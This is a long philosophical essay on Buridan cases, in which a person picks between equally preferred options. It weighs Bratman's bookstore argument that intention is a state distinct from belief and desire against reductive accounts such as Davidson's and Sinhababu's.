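# Buridan cases: picking between equally preferred options, and whether intention is more than belief and desire

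## What it is to pick between equally preferred options

A Buridan case is a situation in which a person wants one of several options, can have only one, and prefers none of them to the others. The name comes from Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical example that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to go to one before the other. People can still choose in such cases. For example, a shopper who wants tomato soup and finds two cans of the same brand side by side, at the same price and equally easy to reach, simply takes one. She can explain why she bought soup, but any reason she could give for taking the left can would apply equally to the right one.

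Philosophers have used the example in disputes about free will and about whether everything has a sufficient reason, and since the 1980s in a dispute about intention. By the time the shopper reaches for the left can, something has settled which can she will take. Her liking for tomato soup cannot have settled it, because it favours both cans equally. Some philosophers conclude that an intention must be a separate state from any belief or desire. Others think that beliefs and desires, described carefully enough, can fully account for intention.

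### Belief, desire, preference and intention

To believe something is to take it to be true. The shopper, for example, believes that both cans contain soup. To desire something is to feel some pull towards it, or to see some good in it. She can want soup, want to skip dinner and want to save the money, all at the same time. To prefer soup to salad is to rank soup above salad, all things considered. To intend to do something is to be settled on doing it. Someone who intends to cook soup tonight has stopped asking what to cook, at least until something new comes up.

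Ulatowski (2021), in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, uses terms from the American philosopher Michael Bratman to distinguish desire, which influences conduct, from intention, which controls it. The shopper may spend all evening wanting to skip dinner and still not skip it. But if she intends to cook soup, then, other things being equal, she will cook it. She might not if she changes her mind or the gas runs out.

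To reduce intention to belief and desire would be to show that the controlling state consists entirely of beliefs and desires. The usual model is temperature. Once a physicist has described how the molecules of a gas move, there is no further fact about how hot the gas is. On a simple desire-belief reduction of the same kind, to intend to take the left can is to want to take it more than one wants to do anything else available, and to believe that one will take it. A complete list of the shopper's beliefs and desires would then include her intentions. Anyone who rejects every such reduction has to allow that two shoppers could have all the same beliefs and desires and still differ in what they intend. Buridan cases look like the natural place to find such a pair, and Bratman used one against Donald Davidson, who had tried to explain intentions as judgments about what is desirable.

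The question matters in practice when one person acts for another. A friend who shops for her and knows exactly how she ranks every can on the shelf still does not know that she had settled on the left one.

Ulatowski sets out the case with three conditions: the person can take only one of two options, x or y; she prefers neither to the other; and she prefers having one of them to having none. Without the first condition, she could put both cans in her basket. Without the third, she could leave the shop, since a tie between two things she doesn't want is no problem for her. The second condition matters most, and it is weaker than it looks, because she can lack a preference between the two without ranking them exactly equal.

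The first condition concerns what the person is able to do. The second and third concern how she ranks the options, so the options need not be identical. One can of soup might hold a gram more than the other. As Champagne (2015) points out in *Don't Be an Ass*, the shopper's preferences have to be equally strong, and a small physical difference doesn't affect them unless she cares about it. An experimenter could tell her the contents of both cans to any number of decimal places, but on Champagne's account the Buridan case begins when the match is perfect or "she simply stops caring, whichever comes first."

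### The ass and its ancestors

Aristotle told a version of the story long before Buridan. In *On the Heavens*, he mentions a man who is exactly as hungry as he is thirsty, stands equally far from food and drink, and so has to stay where he is. Aristotle was interested in why the earth keeps its place, not in the man's psychology. He compared the man's situation to a theory he rejected, that the earth stays put because it is at the centre and has no more reason to move in one direction than in any other.

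The Persian theologian al-Ghazali, writing in the eleventh century, imagined a man facing two equally tempting dates. The man will take one, so al-Ghazali concluded that anyone who studies how choice works must admit "a quality the nature of which is to differentiate between two similar things" (quoted in Champagne). He used this quality to defend the belief that God began the world at one moment although other moments would have done equally well, but he claimed that humans have it too. Of all the early versions, his comes closest to the modern argument about intention, because he infers a capacity that is not itself a liking for one date over the other.

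The example is named after John Buridan, who taught in the arts faculty at Paris in the fourteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan*, the donkey appears nowhere in his writings, and later critics most likely invented it as a parody. Buridan held that the will can put off a decision and send a practical judgment back for more thought whenever the goodness of an option is uncertain, as it nearly always is in this life. A critic could reply that a creature with that freedom might defer until it died. The parody is a little unfair, because Buridan allowed the will to defer only where the intellect judges further thought worthwhile, and a starving animal has every reason to judge that it isn't.

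The phrase "Buridan's ass" was in use by the end of the sixteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Buridan* cite a logic text of 1597 that mentions it while denying that animals have any freedom. Spinoza also used the example in his *Ethics*, which he finished in 1676, by which time it was commonplace.

The seventeenth-century rationalist Descartes called the indifference he felt when no reason pushed him either way the lowest grade of freedom and a sign of defective knowledge. Spinoza, another rationalist, doubted whether someone frozen in such a balance would still count as a person, on Champagne's reading. Leibniz, also a rationalist, denied that the balance ever occurs, because he thought perceptions too small to notice always incline the will to one side. Champagne also wonders whether replacing al-Ghazali's man with a donkey prejudiced the Western discussion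 by making the problem easier to laugh at.

Weintraub (2012), in *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?*, separates two questions that run together in this history: whether the ass can take one bundle when nothing inclines it either way, and whether taking one would be rational when it has no sufficient reason for taking that one. She answers yes to both. Ulatowski expects a theory of practical reasoning to identify the option a person should take, and he complains that in these cases we simply take one without the theory playing any part. That seems too much to ask. A theory that tells the shopper to take either can rather than neither has told her everything about what to do that her situation gives her reason to care about. Neither Weintraub's questions nor Ulatowski's complaint addresses the puzzle about intention. Even if the shopper can take the left can, and is perfectly reasonable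 to do so, we can still ask what in her mind made her take that one.

### Picking and choosing

The modern vocabulary comes from "Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. They reserve "choosing" for cases in which differences among a person's preferences determine which alternative she takes. When her preferences are symmetrical, she can only pick. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes their definition of choosing in *Picking vs. Choosing* and names the paper as a major influence on his own work.

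Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, restates the conditions for picking with an example. Someone offers you a bowl of candies that you take to be identical. You may have no more than one, and you would rather have one than none. These are Ulatowski's three conditions again, with strict indifference as the second. She argues that choosing means choosing for a reason, which requires preferring what you choose. You don't prefer any candy to the others, so you can't rationally choose one. She finds the same thought in Leibniz: "In things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice." Leibniz concluded that such ties never arise, whereas Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser accept that they do and call what people do in them picking.

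Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but needs replacing for the very small and the very large. She counts picking among the "small" decisions and calls the large ones, such as whether to leave one's country for good, opting. By "small" she means that the reasons balance, and she says outright that a pick can be significant. A hospital with one dose of a drug and two patients in the same condition, with the same prospects, faces a picking situation if nothing else favors either patient. Any theory that treats picks as too unimportant to involve real intentions would have to account for such cases.

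Picking seems to be common, though none of the sources cited here bases that claim on a count. The 1977 paper uses supermarket shelves as the standard example. An abstract credited to Ullmann-Margalit describes picking as pervasive, especially in commercial societies, where getting about would be much harder if people insisted on choosing instead. Sunstein agrees and adds online shopping and even the voting booth as examples. Supermarket shelves are a complicated case because, as Champagne notes, firms pay to have their products placed where shoppers will notice them. Still, a can's position can affect which one a shopper reaches for without making her prefer it. People also pick when they take an egg from a carton or a chair in an empty waiting room, and such everyday evidence is enough to make it plausible that picking is frequent. Experiments are needed to test whether shoppers' picks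 are as free of any leaning as the description suggests.

### Exact ties and unrankable options

The second condition, that the person prefers neither option, covers two states of mind. She may be indifferent, meaning she ranks the options exactly equal, or she may not rank them at all, not even as equal, in which case they are unrankable for her. These states can be distinguished by sweetening, which means adding a small benefit to one option and checking whether she now prefers it.

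A shopper is indifferent between two cans of the same soup, both priced at $1.80. Then the shop marks the left can down to $1.79. She would rather pay less for the same soup, so she prefers the left can at $1.79 to the left can at $1.80. Since she was indifferent between the left can at $1.80 and the right can, she now prefers the left can to the right one. When two options are exactly tied, any improvement to one of them that she cares about, however small, will break the tie.

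Choices between careers are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist and finds neither life better than the other. Suppose a law firm offers her $80,000 a year, then raises its offer to $80,500. She prefers the legal career at the higher salary to the same career at the lower one. But most people who have faced a similar decision would say that the extra $500 doesn't make them prefer law to music. If she reacts the same way, she didn't rank the two careers exactly equal to begin with, because then any increase in salary would have made her prefer law.

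Ruth Chang calls this the Small Improvement Argument. Suppose that A is neither better nor worse than B, and that A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A but not better than B. Then A and B cannot be equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. The version for preferences is older than the version for values. R. Duncan Luce published a preference version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

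The test works only if the shopper cares about the improvement. If she doesn't bother about single cents, she may not prefer the marked-down can, but that doesn't show that two identical cans are unrankable for her. One can check by asking whether she prefers the cheaper can to that very same can at the old price. If an improvement she cares about fails to tip her, the tie was not exact. If it does tip her, the tie may have been exact, or the improvement may have been big enough to get past a narrow zone in which she had no ranking.

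Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows about value. Some reply that the careers do have a definite order, but we are not in a position to know it. Others, including John Broome, argue that "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, so law is either better than music, worse or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. Chang accepts that none of these three relations holds, but thinks the careers can still be compared because they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

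Most of this dispute can stay open for Buridan cases, because it concerns how the careers compare in value, whereas a Buridan case depends on how a person ranks them. If law is the slightly better life and she cannot tell, she still has two offers and no preference between them. The vagueness reply may also matter for Buridan cases, because if "prefers" is vague too, it could be indeterminate whether some people are in one. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity, two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. So the would-be lawyer might come to prefer law after a week of thought, without any error. She would then no longer be in a Buridan case and would not have to pick.

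Champagne sees no need for Mark Balaguer's distinction between Buridan cases proper, such as a choice between two cans of the same soup, and "torn" decisions between unlike things, such as a can of soup and a banana. He argues that utility is abstract enough to cover both, so we need only adjust the details until the options are equal. That is right for soup and bananas if there is some exact point at which the shopper values them equally. The sweetening test gives a reason to doubt that people always have such a point. For the person choosing between law and music, there may be no salary at which she values the two careers equally, only a wide range of salaries across which she prefers neither. Aristotle's man, placed between food and drink, could well be in that position, but al-Ghazali's man, choosing between two dates, is not.

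Taking an unrankable option is also picking, if picking means taking one option without a reason to take it rather than another. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) calls situations "Hard Cases" when reasons support each of several options but don't favor any one over the rest. The person who signs with the orchestra has plenty of reasons to be a clarinettist, but she may have no reason to be a clarinettist rather than a lawyer.

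### Why a preference ordering cannot settle the pick

The notation x ≽ y means that the shopper ranks x at least as high as y. She prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. She is indifferent between them when both hold, and cannot rank them when neither does. She has three options: taking the left can (a), taking the right can (b) and taking neither (n). She is indifferent between a and b and prefers each to n.

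The best options on a menu are those that she ranks at least as high as everything on it:

Best(X) = {x in X : x ≽ y for every y in X}

Here the set is {a, b}. It leaves out n, which is enough to show that the donkey is making a mistake. But it has two members, and the shopper has to end up with one can. Assigning utilities doesn't settle which one, because if both cans have a utility of 5 and going without has a utility of 0, both cans reach the maximum. Adding a coin toss to the options only makes the tie three-way, since a gamble that gives her the left can with probability p and the right can otherwise has an expected utility of 5p + 5(1 − p) = 5.

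No rule based only on her ranking can select just one of the cans, because swapping a and b everywhere in the ranking leaves it unchanged. The rule must therefore treat them alike, so if it selects a, it also selects b. To get a single can, somebody has to add an instruction that distinguishes them, such as "take whichever is further left", and nothing in her preferences favours that over "take whichever is further right".

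Unrankable options need a small change to the definition. If neither a ≽ b nor b ≽ a holds, then nothing on the menu ranks at least as high as everything else, and Best(X) is empty. The usual repair is to look for options that nothing beats:

Max(X) = {x in X : there is no y in X with y ≻ x}

This set is {a, b} once more, and swapping a and b again leaves the ranking of these three options unchanged. But being unranked does not make a and b equal. Music is unranked against both the legal career at $80,000 and the one at $80,500. If unranked options were equal, the two legal careers would be equal to each other, but she prefers the one that pays more.

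Decision theorists commonly start with a partial ordering by preference, add indifference to make it complete, and say no more about indifference, according to an abstract in *Rationality, Choice, and Morality*, the 1977 issue of Social Research in which "Picking and Choosing" appeared. This approach assumes that no options are unrankable, and it doesn't explain what happens in exact ties. As Champagne says, indifference may come before an action but cannot prompt it. Saying that the shopper was indifferent describes her state just before she took the left can. An observer who knew her whole ranking, and knew that she was perfectly rational, could predict that she would leave with soup but not which can.

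But she has other beliefs and desires besides her ranking of the cans. She wants to get home, and believes that dithering will make her late. The left can may have caught her eye a moment earlier. By the time her arm is moving, she very likely believes that she is about to take the left one. A defender of the desire-belief reduction can look among such states for whatever settled the pick, so the tie alone does not refute the reduction. Her preferences did not select the left can, but it takes a further premise to conclude that no belief or desire of hers did.

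## The argument that a pick requires a state beyond belief and desire

A shopper settles on a can of soup and takes it almost at the same moment, so it is hard to see what the settling consists of. Michael Bratman used a case in which hours can pass between settling on an option and acting on it. As Ulatowski describes it, a man can stop at one of two bookstores but not both, and he judges that stopping at either would be equally desirable.

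Suppose he decides at noon to go to bookstore A at five. During the afternoon he looks up the bus to A and agrees to meet a friend at the café next door. When a colleague suggests a haircut near bookstore B, he replies that he'll be on the other side of town. Yet if someone had asked him just after noon which store was better, he would have said he liked them equally, just as he did at breakfast. Something about him changed at noon, but apparently not his opinion of the bookstores.

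### What the settled state does

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) describes people as planning creatures. They decide in advance what to do, sometimes settling on one of several equally attractive options, and their plans then guide and coordinate their actions in ways that ordinary desires and beliefs don't. He thinks it natural to conclude that intentions are distinct states of mind.

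Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, takes a list of the roles of intention from Bratman. An intention controls conduct. It is also stable, meaning that it tends to persist, though relevant new information can lead the person to reconsider. People also reason from their intentions, as the man does when he looks up the bus and turns down the haircut.

Something could get him to bookstore A without playing these roles. Mintoff discusses Howard Sobel's example of a woman who handcuffs herself to the stove to make sure she doesn't answer the door. The handcuffs will keep her from answering it, but she can't reconsider them, and she doesn't reason from them to further steps. She may even be struggling to get to the door. So if someone claims a random flicker in the man's brain settled the matter at noon, we can still ask what state the flicker left him in.

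In steps, the argument from the bookstores runs as follows:

1. The man knows that he can visit only one bookstore. He would rather visit one than neither, and he prefers neither to the other.
2. At noon he settles on A, and he is not irrational to do so.
3. He then intends to go to A and does not intend to go to B.
4. He still prefers neither bookstore to the other.
5. So his intention to go to A is not a preference for A.
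6. None of his other beliefs and desires, alone or together, does the work of the intention.
7. So his intention is something over and above his beliefs and desires.

Step 4 is most plausible in the first minutes after noon, before the friend sets out for the café and the man has an ordinary reason to prefer A. If the colleague had offered him a lift to B at one minute past twelve, he could have accepted without the sense of loss he would have felt if he had come to prefer A.

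Ulatowski doubts that plans help in Buridan cases at all. He imagines Colleen, who plans to buy a Pepsi from the left of two rows in the shop's refrigerator but arrives to find three rows, so she can no longer be sure which bottle her plan was about. Bratman would let her drop the plan and make another, but Ulatowski replies that a plan she can abandon at the time of action has no purpose. However, a plan can serve a purpose before it is dropped. If bookstore A turned out to be closed, the man would drop his plan too, but by then it would have spared him an afternoon of wondering and let his friend know where to go. Ulatowski has a point about the Pepsi, because Colleen gains nothing by settling on a row in advance. An intention to take one option rather than another is noticeably useful only when something else depends on which option it is.

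### The dilemma for Davidson

Donald Davidson came to think that to intend to do something is to judge "all-out" that doing it is desirable. An all-out judgment is a person's verdict after weighing everything, rather than a judgment that the act has one point in its favour. Bratman noticed that such a verdict is implicitly a comparison between the act and its alternatives, and asked how strong the comparison has to be.

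If intending to go to one place requires judging that going there is strictly more desirable than going to the other, then the man doesn't intend to go to A or to B, because he judges the two equally desirable. But he has settled on A and is looking up the bus. If intending requires only judging that going there is at least as desirable as going to the other, then he intends to go to A and also intends to go to B, although he knows he can't do both.

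It can be rational to have desires that can't all be satisfied. Bratman could want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both. But it would be irrational for him to intend both, because he forms intentions largely to coordinate what he does, and he can't coordinate anything around a plan he knows he can't carry out. Bratman therefore holds that rational intentions agglomerate, meaning that if it is rational to intend one thing and, at the same time, rational to intend another, it should be possible and rational to intend both together.

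Agglomeration may have exceptions. Dellsén and Sharadin (2017), in *The Beliefs and Intentions of Buridan's Ass*, borrow a case from Simon Goldstein in which Susan strongly intends to visit each of 20 cathedrals but also strongly intends to skip one, because she can afford only 19 entrance fees. She seems sensible. Dellsén and Sharadin explain this by supposing that intentions come in degrees. If we treat the degrees like probabilities, Susan could be 95 percent set on each cathedral and expect to visit 20 × 0.95 = 19 of them. The same arithmetic doesn't help with the bookstores. The man can make only one visit, so if he is equally set on each store, he can be at most 50 percent set on either, which is too little to count as being settled on both.

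The weaker comparison, that A is at least as desirable as B, can't be the intention either, because the man made it before noon as well. If it were, he would already have intended at breakfast to go to A, and settling on A would have changed nothing.

Davidson's view has defenders such as Ulatowski, who argues that an all-out judgment can take the man's plans into account. It is also unclear whether Davidson's later view reduced intention to belief and desire. In *Davidson on Pure Intending*, Hossein Khani (2021) reads it as saying that an intention is an irreducible state that consists in making an all-out judgment. If that reading is right, Bratman could refute Davidson without refuting any reduction of intention to belief and desire.

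### Whether a person could rationally come to prefer one option

Mintoff (2001), in *Buridan's Ass and Reducible Intentions*, criticizes a broader view, on which a person who settles on one of several equally good options comes to prefer it or judge it preferable. The philosopher Robert Audi's account of intention is an example, since it combines a strongest desire with a belief that one will probably act on that desire. Someone who holds such a view can reject step 4 and say that the man did come to prefer A at noon.

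Mintoff replies that a person could not rationally form such intentions, or reason from them, without breaking with several long-standing commitments in philosophy. One is that a rational person judges one thing better than another only if he has some evidence that it is. The man has compared the bookstores and found no reason to prefer one. If settling on A means judging it better, he makes that judgment without evidence and so is not being rational.

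Another commitment is that people normally reconsider a question only when they have new information. At breakfast the man had considered the stores and judged them equally good, and by noon he had learned nothing more about them. Normally he would have no reason to reconsider that judgment, let alone change it. On the view Mintoff attacks, he has to do both before he can go and buy a book.

A reductionist could reply that the man's judgment doesn't change and he just comes to want A more. People do want things without evidence. But then his preference no longer matches his judgment of what is preferable, and philosophers have generally expected the two to match in a rational person. We think something has gone wrong with someone who judges that she should go home but still prefers another drink, whereas nothing seems to have gone wrong with the man who settled on bookstore A.

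Rabinowicz holds that a person may rationally prefer either of two careers that are on a par. If he is right, the match between preference and judgment is less strict, and Mintoff's argument is therefore stronger for two equally good bookstores than for two careers.

Mintoff's remaining complaint, that reduction attributes overly complex motives to people, applies only to some versions of it. Wayne Davis's account may be one of them. Davis holds that a person intends to do something when he believes that he will do it because his desire to do it will move him. The man would then need a belief about the effect of his own desire, and it is easy to imagine him heading for the bus without one.

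These points are about rationality, so people may still form groundless preferences whenever they pick. A determined reductionist could accept that every pick involves a small, harmless lapse in rationality. I don't think this refutes reductionism, but it is a lot to accept.

### How much the bookstore case proves

The most modest conclusion from the case is that an intention is not a judgment about which option is best, because the man intends to go to A and not to B but judges neither better. His intention also can't be the weaker judgment that A is at least as desirable as B, because he made that judgment before he settled on either. This part of the argument looks sound if he really has the intention.

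To show that an intention is not a person's strongest desire, the argument also needs the man's desires to go to each store to stay equally strong after noon, since he could judge the stores equally good and still want to go to A slightly more. Mintoff's link between preference and judgment gives some support for this in a rational person. But Dellsén and Sharadin treat it as a truism that when people do something intentionally, they are more strongly motivated to do it than anything else they could do instead. So by the time the man walks into bookstore A, his motivation to go there is the strongest he has. Bratman's case can therefore show an intention without a strongest desire only in the hours before the man goes. This is another reason why it works better than the example of the can of soup.

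The full conclusion, that an intention is not any combination of beliefs and desires, depends on step 6, which the bookstore case does little to establish. Speaks (2004), in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, points out that objections to identifying intention with a belief, or with a desire, may not apply to complex combinations of the two. He also reports Gilbert Harman's complaint that nobody has suggested a plausible analysis of this kind. That is a reason to doubt that intention is such a combination, but as Speaks notes, rejecting candidates one by one can't rule out a combination nobody has thought of.

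An obvious candidate is the man's belief that he will go to A. Speaks describes a case of Bratman's in which someone intends to stop at a store on the way home but knows he is absent-minded, and so believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't. If the man with the bookstores is equally absent-minded, he can settle on A without believing that he will get there. This rules out only the first candidate, because he may still believe that he is more likely to end up at A than at B, and he still wants to stop wondering about it.

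The conclusion also depends on how broadly we use the word "desire". Tolvanen (2019), in *Intentions in tension*, notes that philosophers often use it for any positive attitude towards an action, and that they disagree about whether desires in this broad sense include intentions. If they do include intentions, an intention is a desire by definition and the reduction is trivial. A worthwhile reduction has to explain the man's behaviour using beliefs and desires that we can describe without mentioning what he is settled on.

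### Whether he rationally intends one visit rather than the other

All three conclusions assume that the man rationally intends to go to A and not to B. Bratman gives a reason to be careful about assumptions like this. He imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The machines are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets. He knows this, but he tries for both because it improves his chances of hitting one. If he hits the first target, he hits it intentionally. But if he had intended to hit it, he would equally have intended to hit the other, and it would have been irrational to intend both. Since his strategy was reasonable, Bratman concludes that he did not intend to hit either target. A person can therefore do something intentionally without having intended to do it, so long as she intended something.

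The shopper could be in a similar position. She intends to take a can of soup, and in carrying out that intention she intentionally takes the left one. But she may never have intended to take the left can in particular. If so, there is no such intention to reduce to belief and desire.

Dellsén and Sharadin start from a puzzle about the donkey. It can rationally go to the left bundle without a stronger reason to go left, but it can't rationally believe that the left bundle has more hay without a stronger reason to believe that. Harman, Weintraub and others have taken this to reveal a difference between practical and theoretical rationality. Dellsén and Sharadin think belief should be compared with intention instead of action, because an intention is also a state of mind with a content.

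They also hold that intentions, like beliefs, come in degrees. A father may strongly intend to buy his daughter a birthday present, less strongly intend to buy her a book, and even less strongly intend to buy one about Winnie-the-Pooh. On their principle, it is rational to intend one thing more strongly than another only if there are stronger reasons to intend it. The donkey should therefore have a very strong intention to go to one bundle or the other, and equally strong intentions to go left and to go right. It can still go left without being irrational, because rationality can't require the impossible and the donkey can't split its body between the bundles as it splits its intentions.

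If they are right, a rational man could not intend to go to A more strongly than to B, and the bookstore argument would fail at step 3. Their main support for the principle is a version of the sweetening test. Suppose the donkey arbitrarily intends to go left with strength 0.6 and right with strength 0.3, then learns that the right bundle has one more straw. It strengthens its intention to go right to, say, 0.4. It has responded to the new reason, but it still intends more strongly to go to the smaller bundle. If it had begun with equal intentions, any increase would have made its intention to go right the stronger one.

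One could avoid this result with a weaker rule, that nobody should intend the worse option as strongly as the better one. Dellsén and Sharadin reply that the best explanation of this rule is that the strength of an intention should be proportional to the strength of the reasons for it, which would also require equal intentions in a tie. But a planner can explain the rule another way. If an intention is either on or off, the donkey that hears about the extra straw can reopen the question, drop its intention to go left and form an intention to go right, without having to make one intention stronger than the other. The man also benefits from an intention that doesn't change with every small shift in his reasons, because he has an afternoon to organise around it.

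Dellsén and Sharadin deny that the donkey must intend to go left more strongly than it intends to go right when it intentionally goes left. Someone can strongly intend to finish her book manuscript, less strongly intend to watch the last season of *The Wire*, and intentionally watch television anyway. She was more motivated to watch television, even though she intended it less strongly. The example is convincing about her, but she is weak-willed, so it may not extend to the man on his way to bookstore A, who is not.

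The principle also has a gap, which Dellsén and Sharadin acknowledge. It applies only when a person has some degree of intention towards each option, so it doesn't forbid the man to intend to go to A while having no degree of intention about B. Whether this saves step 3 depends on what it is to have no degree of intention. They lean towards treating a missing degree of belief as a completely indeterminate one, and would treat intention similarly. But the man's attitude to B doesn't look indeterminate, since he has ruled B out and turned down a haircut because of it.

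The afternoon of planning is the hardest thing for them to explain. They could say that he picked an action at each stage, such as looking up the bus to A rather than the bus to B, and that arranging to meet his friend then gave him a real reason to intend A more strongly. But suppose the phone rings just after he has settled on A, before he has done anything about it. When he hangs up, he asks how to get to A without reconsidering which store to visit. Something kept the matter settled during the call, and two equally strong intentions could not have done it. This makes step 3 more plausible for the bookstores than for the soup, although it doesn't show that what lasted through the call was anything other than beliefs and desires.

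### Settling a question that has no true answer

Risberg (2023) approaches the same gap from ethics in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*. He argues that the question of what to do differs from that of what one ought to do, and that it can stay open for someone who knows every truth, including every truth about what she ought to do. Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, he holds that she answers it by forming an intention. Since an intention is neither true nor false, the question has no true answer.

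Risberg's argument doesn't involve equal options. Suppose you could prevent great suffering by telling a lie, but you know that, all things considered, you ought not to tell it. You might go along with this and tell the truth, find it outrageous and lie anyway, or remain undecided even though you have nothing left to learn about what you ought to do. Risberg thinks all these reactions make sense, and that the last two would not if knowing what you ought to do settled what to do.

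Some philosophers will deny that a person who fully accepts that she ought to tell the truth can still be wondering what to do. A Buridan case avoids that dispute. The shopper can know that she may take either can and ought not to leave without one, and still have to settle which to take, without defying any norm. But her case supports only part of Risberg's claim. It shows that the truths about what she ought to do can leave a question open when they favour neither option. Risberg thinks they can do so even when they favour one.

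His argument supports the modest conclusion that being settled on something is not a belief about what one ought to do. He doesn't try to show that it isn't some other kind of belief. He assumes that an intention to do something is not simply the belief that one will do it, and refers to well-known problems with the opposite view. He also doesn't rule out that being settled is a kind of desire. On his account, the attitude that answers the question of what to do is neither true nor false and leads a person to act when she can, and a strong enough desire might fit that description too.

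## Attempts to explain the pick by belief and desire alone

The bookstore case leaves room for reducing intention to desire and belief. If the man's beliefs and desires changed at noon in a way that kept him inclined towards bookstore A until five, they explain his afternoon without any further state. But it is hard to specify a change that would do this. It must make him inclined towards A although he likes the stores equally, and it must keep him inclined that way while he answers the phone and turns down a haircut. Most proposals explain one of these effects much better than the other.

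### A trivial reason or a coin

Davidson replied to Bratman that a person who has to decide, and sees no obvious ground for deciding, finds some other ground, which may be as trivial as the way a coin lands. The person then judges A strictly more desirable than B, if only because the coin came up heads. This would save the view that to intend to go to A is to judge that going there is best. It also fits a remark of Davidson's, quoted by Ulatowski, that an intention about the future is "like an interim report" on what seems desirable given what the person now knows, which includes how the coin landed.

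But before the man can use the coin, he must pick which option heads stands for, and he has no more reason to assign it to A than to B. Other grounds for choosing have the same problem. If A has a blue sign and B has a longer name, and he chooses by the sign, he has picked the sign over the name.

Davidson could stop this regress by saying that the man doesn't choose his reason. The blue sign comes to mind and he goes along with it. That is a believable description of many picks, but it means that a stray thought broke the tie and the man had a reason only afterwards.

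It is also unclear that the coin's result supports the judgment that A is better. Suppose the coin lands heads, but the man ignores it and goes to B. He still gets an equally good bookstore and stops dithering. He has a reason to prefer A only if he cares about doing what the coin indicated, and he would naturally care because he had settled on following it, which is another intention Davidson has to explain.

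Davidson's reply also predicts that the man will now rank A at least slightly above B and be able to say why. Some people who toss a coin may describe their choice this way. But a shopper can take the can on the left and sincerely say that she had no reason to prefer it.

### A passing change in desire

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, does without a judgment about which option is best. On his account, a person intends that something come about if, for some behaviour and some situation:

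1. she desires that it come about;
2. she believes that the situation will arise, and that the behaviour would then make what she desires more likely;
3. if she came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would make her start on the behaviour without further practical reasoning.

The intention is the desire itself, when the other two conditions hold. For the man with the bookstores, the desire is to browse at A, the situation is the end of the working day, and the behaviour is catching the bus to A. The second condition asks only that the behaviour raise the chance of success. A basketball player who shoots from beyond halfway as time runs out intends to score, although he knows that he will probably miss. The third condition excludes desires that lose to stronger ones, because the force in favour of acting has to exceed the force against it. Sinhababu calculates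 that force by multiplication:

motivational force = strength of the desire × rise in the probability of satisfying it

Suppose the man's desire to visit each store has a strength of 10. He thinks catching the bus to either store would raise his chance of browsing there from 0 to only 0.9, because the store may close early. The force towards each store is 10 × 0.9 = 9. The forces are equal, so he doesn't yet intend to go to either store.

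Now suppose the strength of his desire for A rises to 10.1, perhaps because he remembers an armchair in the basement. The force towards A becomes 10.1 × 0.9 = 9.09, compared with 9 for B. That small margin is enough to satisfy the third condition, so he intends to go to A.

Desires do drift in this way. Sinhababu thinks that a vivid image of something we desire strengthens the desire, even when the image tells us nothing new. In his example, Susie plans to break up with Robert, knowing exactly how charming he will be when she tells him, but changes her mind when she sees him. Remembering an armchair could have a similar but much weaker effect. This explanation of the tipping is better than the coin, because the man needs no reason for his desire to drift and doesn't have to revise his opinion of the stores. Mintoff could still object that the man's preference no longer matches his judgment,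 but the mismatch is about one percent.

The explanation works better for choosing between bookstores than between cans of soup. The shopper has one relevant desire, for soup, and either can would satisfy it. If that desire rises to 10.1, the force towards each one rises to 9.09 and the tie remains. To break the tie, something must change her desire for the left can in particular, or her estimate of how easily she could get it.

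The larger problem arises because the third condition, as Tolvanen points out, has to hold for as long as a person has the intention. If the man's desire for A drifts back to 10, the forces are equal again, the condition fails, and he no longer intends to go to A. If his desire for B then rises to 10.1, he intends to go to B. On the arithmetic alone, he would repeatedly gain, lose and switch intentions as his desires fluctuated.

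Sinhababu accepts that people waver when their desires are nearly equal in strength. He describes Tanya, who changes her mind between vodka and tequila several times on her way from the table to the bar. Her intention to accept an excellent job is much firmer, because a slight change in her desires wouldn't reverse it. The example is realistic, and it counts against the view that intentions always resist reconsideration. But a follower of Bratman can say, as Tolvanen expects, that Tanya hasn't settled on a drink until she stops changing her mind. Nothing else in her evening depends on which drink she orders, so she has little to gain by settling early.

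In the afternoon, the man is also less easily moved to switch from A than he would be with the two desires alone. Sinhababu allows several desires to favour one action, as when someone drinks whiskey both for the taste and to get drunk. By two o'clock the man has promised to meet a friend next to A. If his desire to keep the promise has a strength of 4, and catching the bus to A raises his chance of keeping it by 0.9, this desire adds 3.6 to the force towards A. That force is then 12.6 against 9, so a change of a tenth in either of the original desires no longer matters.

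So the account predicts wavering mainly in the first minutes after noon, before the man has planned or done anything based on his pick. Suppose his desire for A falls back to 10 during the phone call. His desires for the two stores then give him no more reason to look for the bus to A than for the bus to B. If people in his position reliably look for the bus to A anyway, something besides those two desires must explain why.

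Alfred Mele attacks the link between motivation and intention with a case that involves no tie. In the version Tolvanen gives, Alan's strongest motivation is to humiliate Carl at a party later that day, and he knows from experience that he probably will, but he has decided to resist. Mele concludes that Alan doesn't intend to humiliate Carl, despite this motivation and belief. Michael Ridge, another defender of the reduction, replies that Alan does intend it, and merely has a second-order attitude that opposes his intention. Ridge adds that if Alan went on to humiliate Carl, nobody would believe him when he said he hadn't intended to. Tolvanen answers that this last point is about Alan at the party, whereas Mele's claim is about Alan beforehand.

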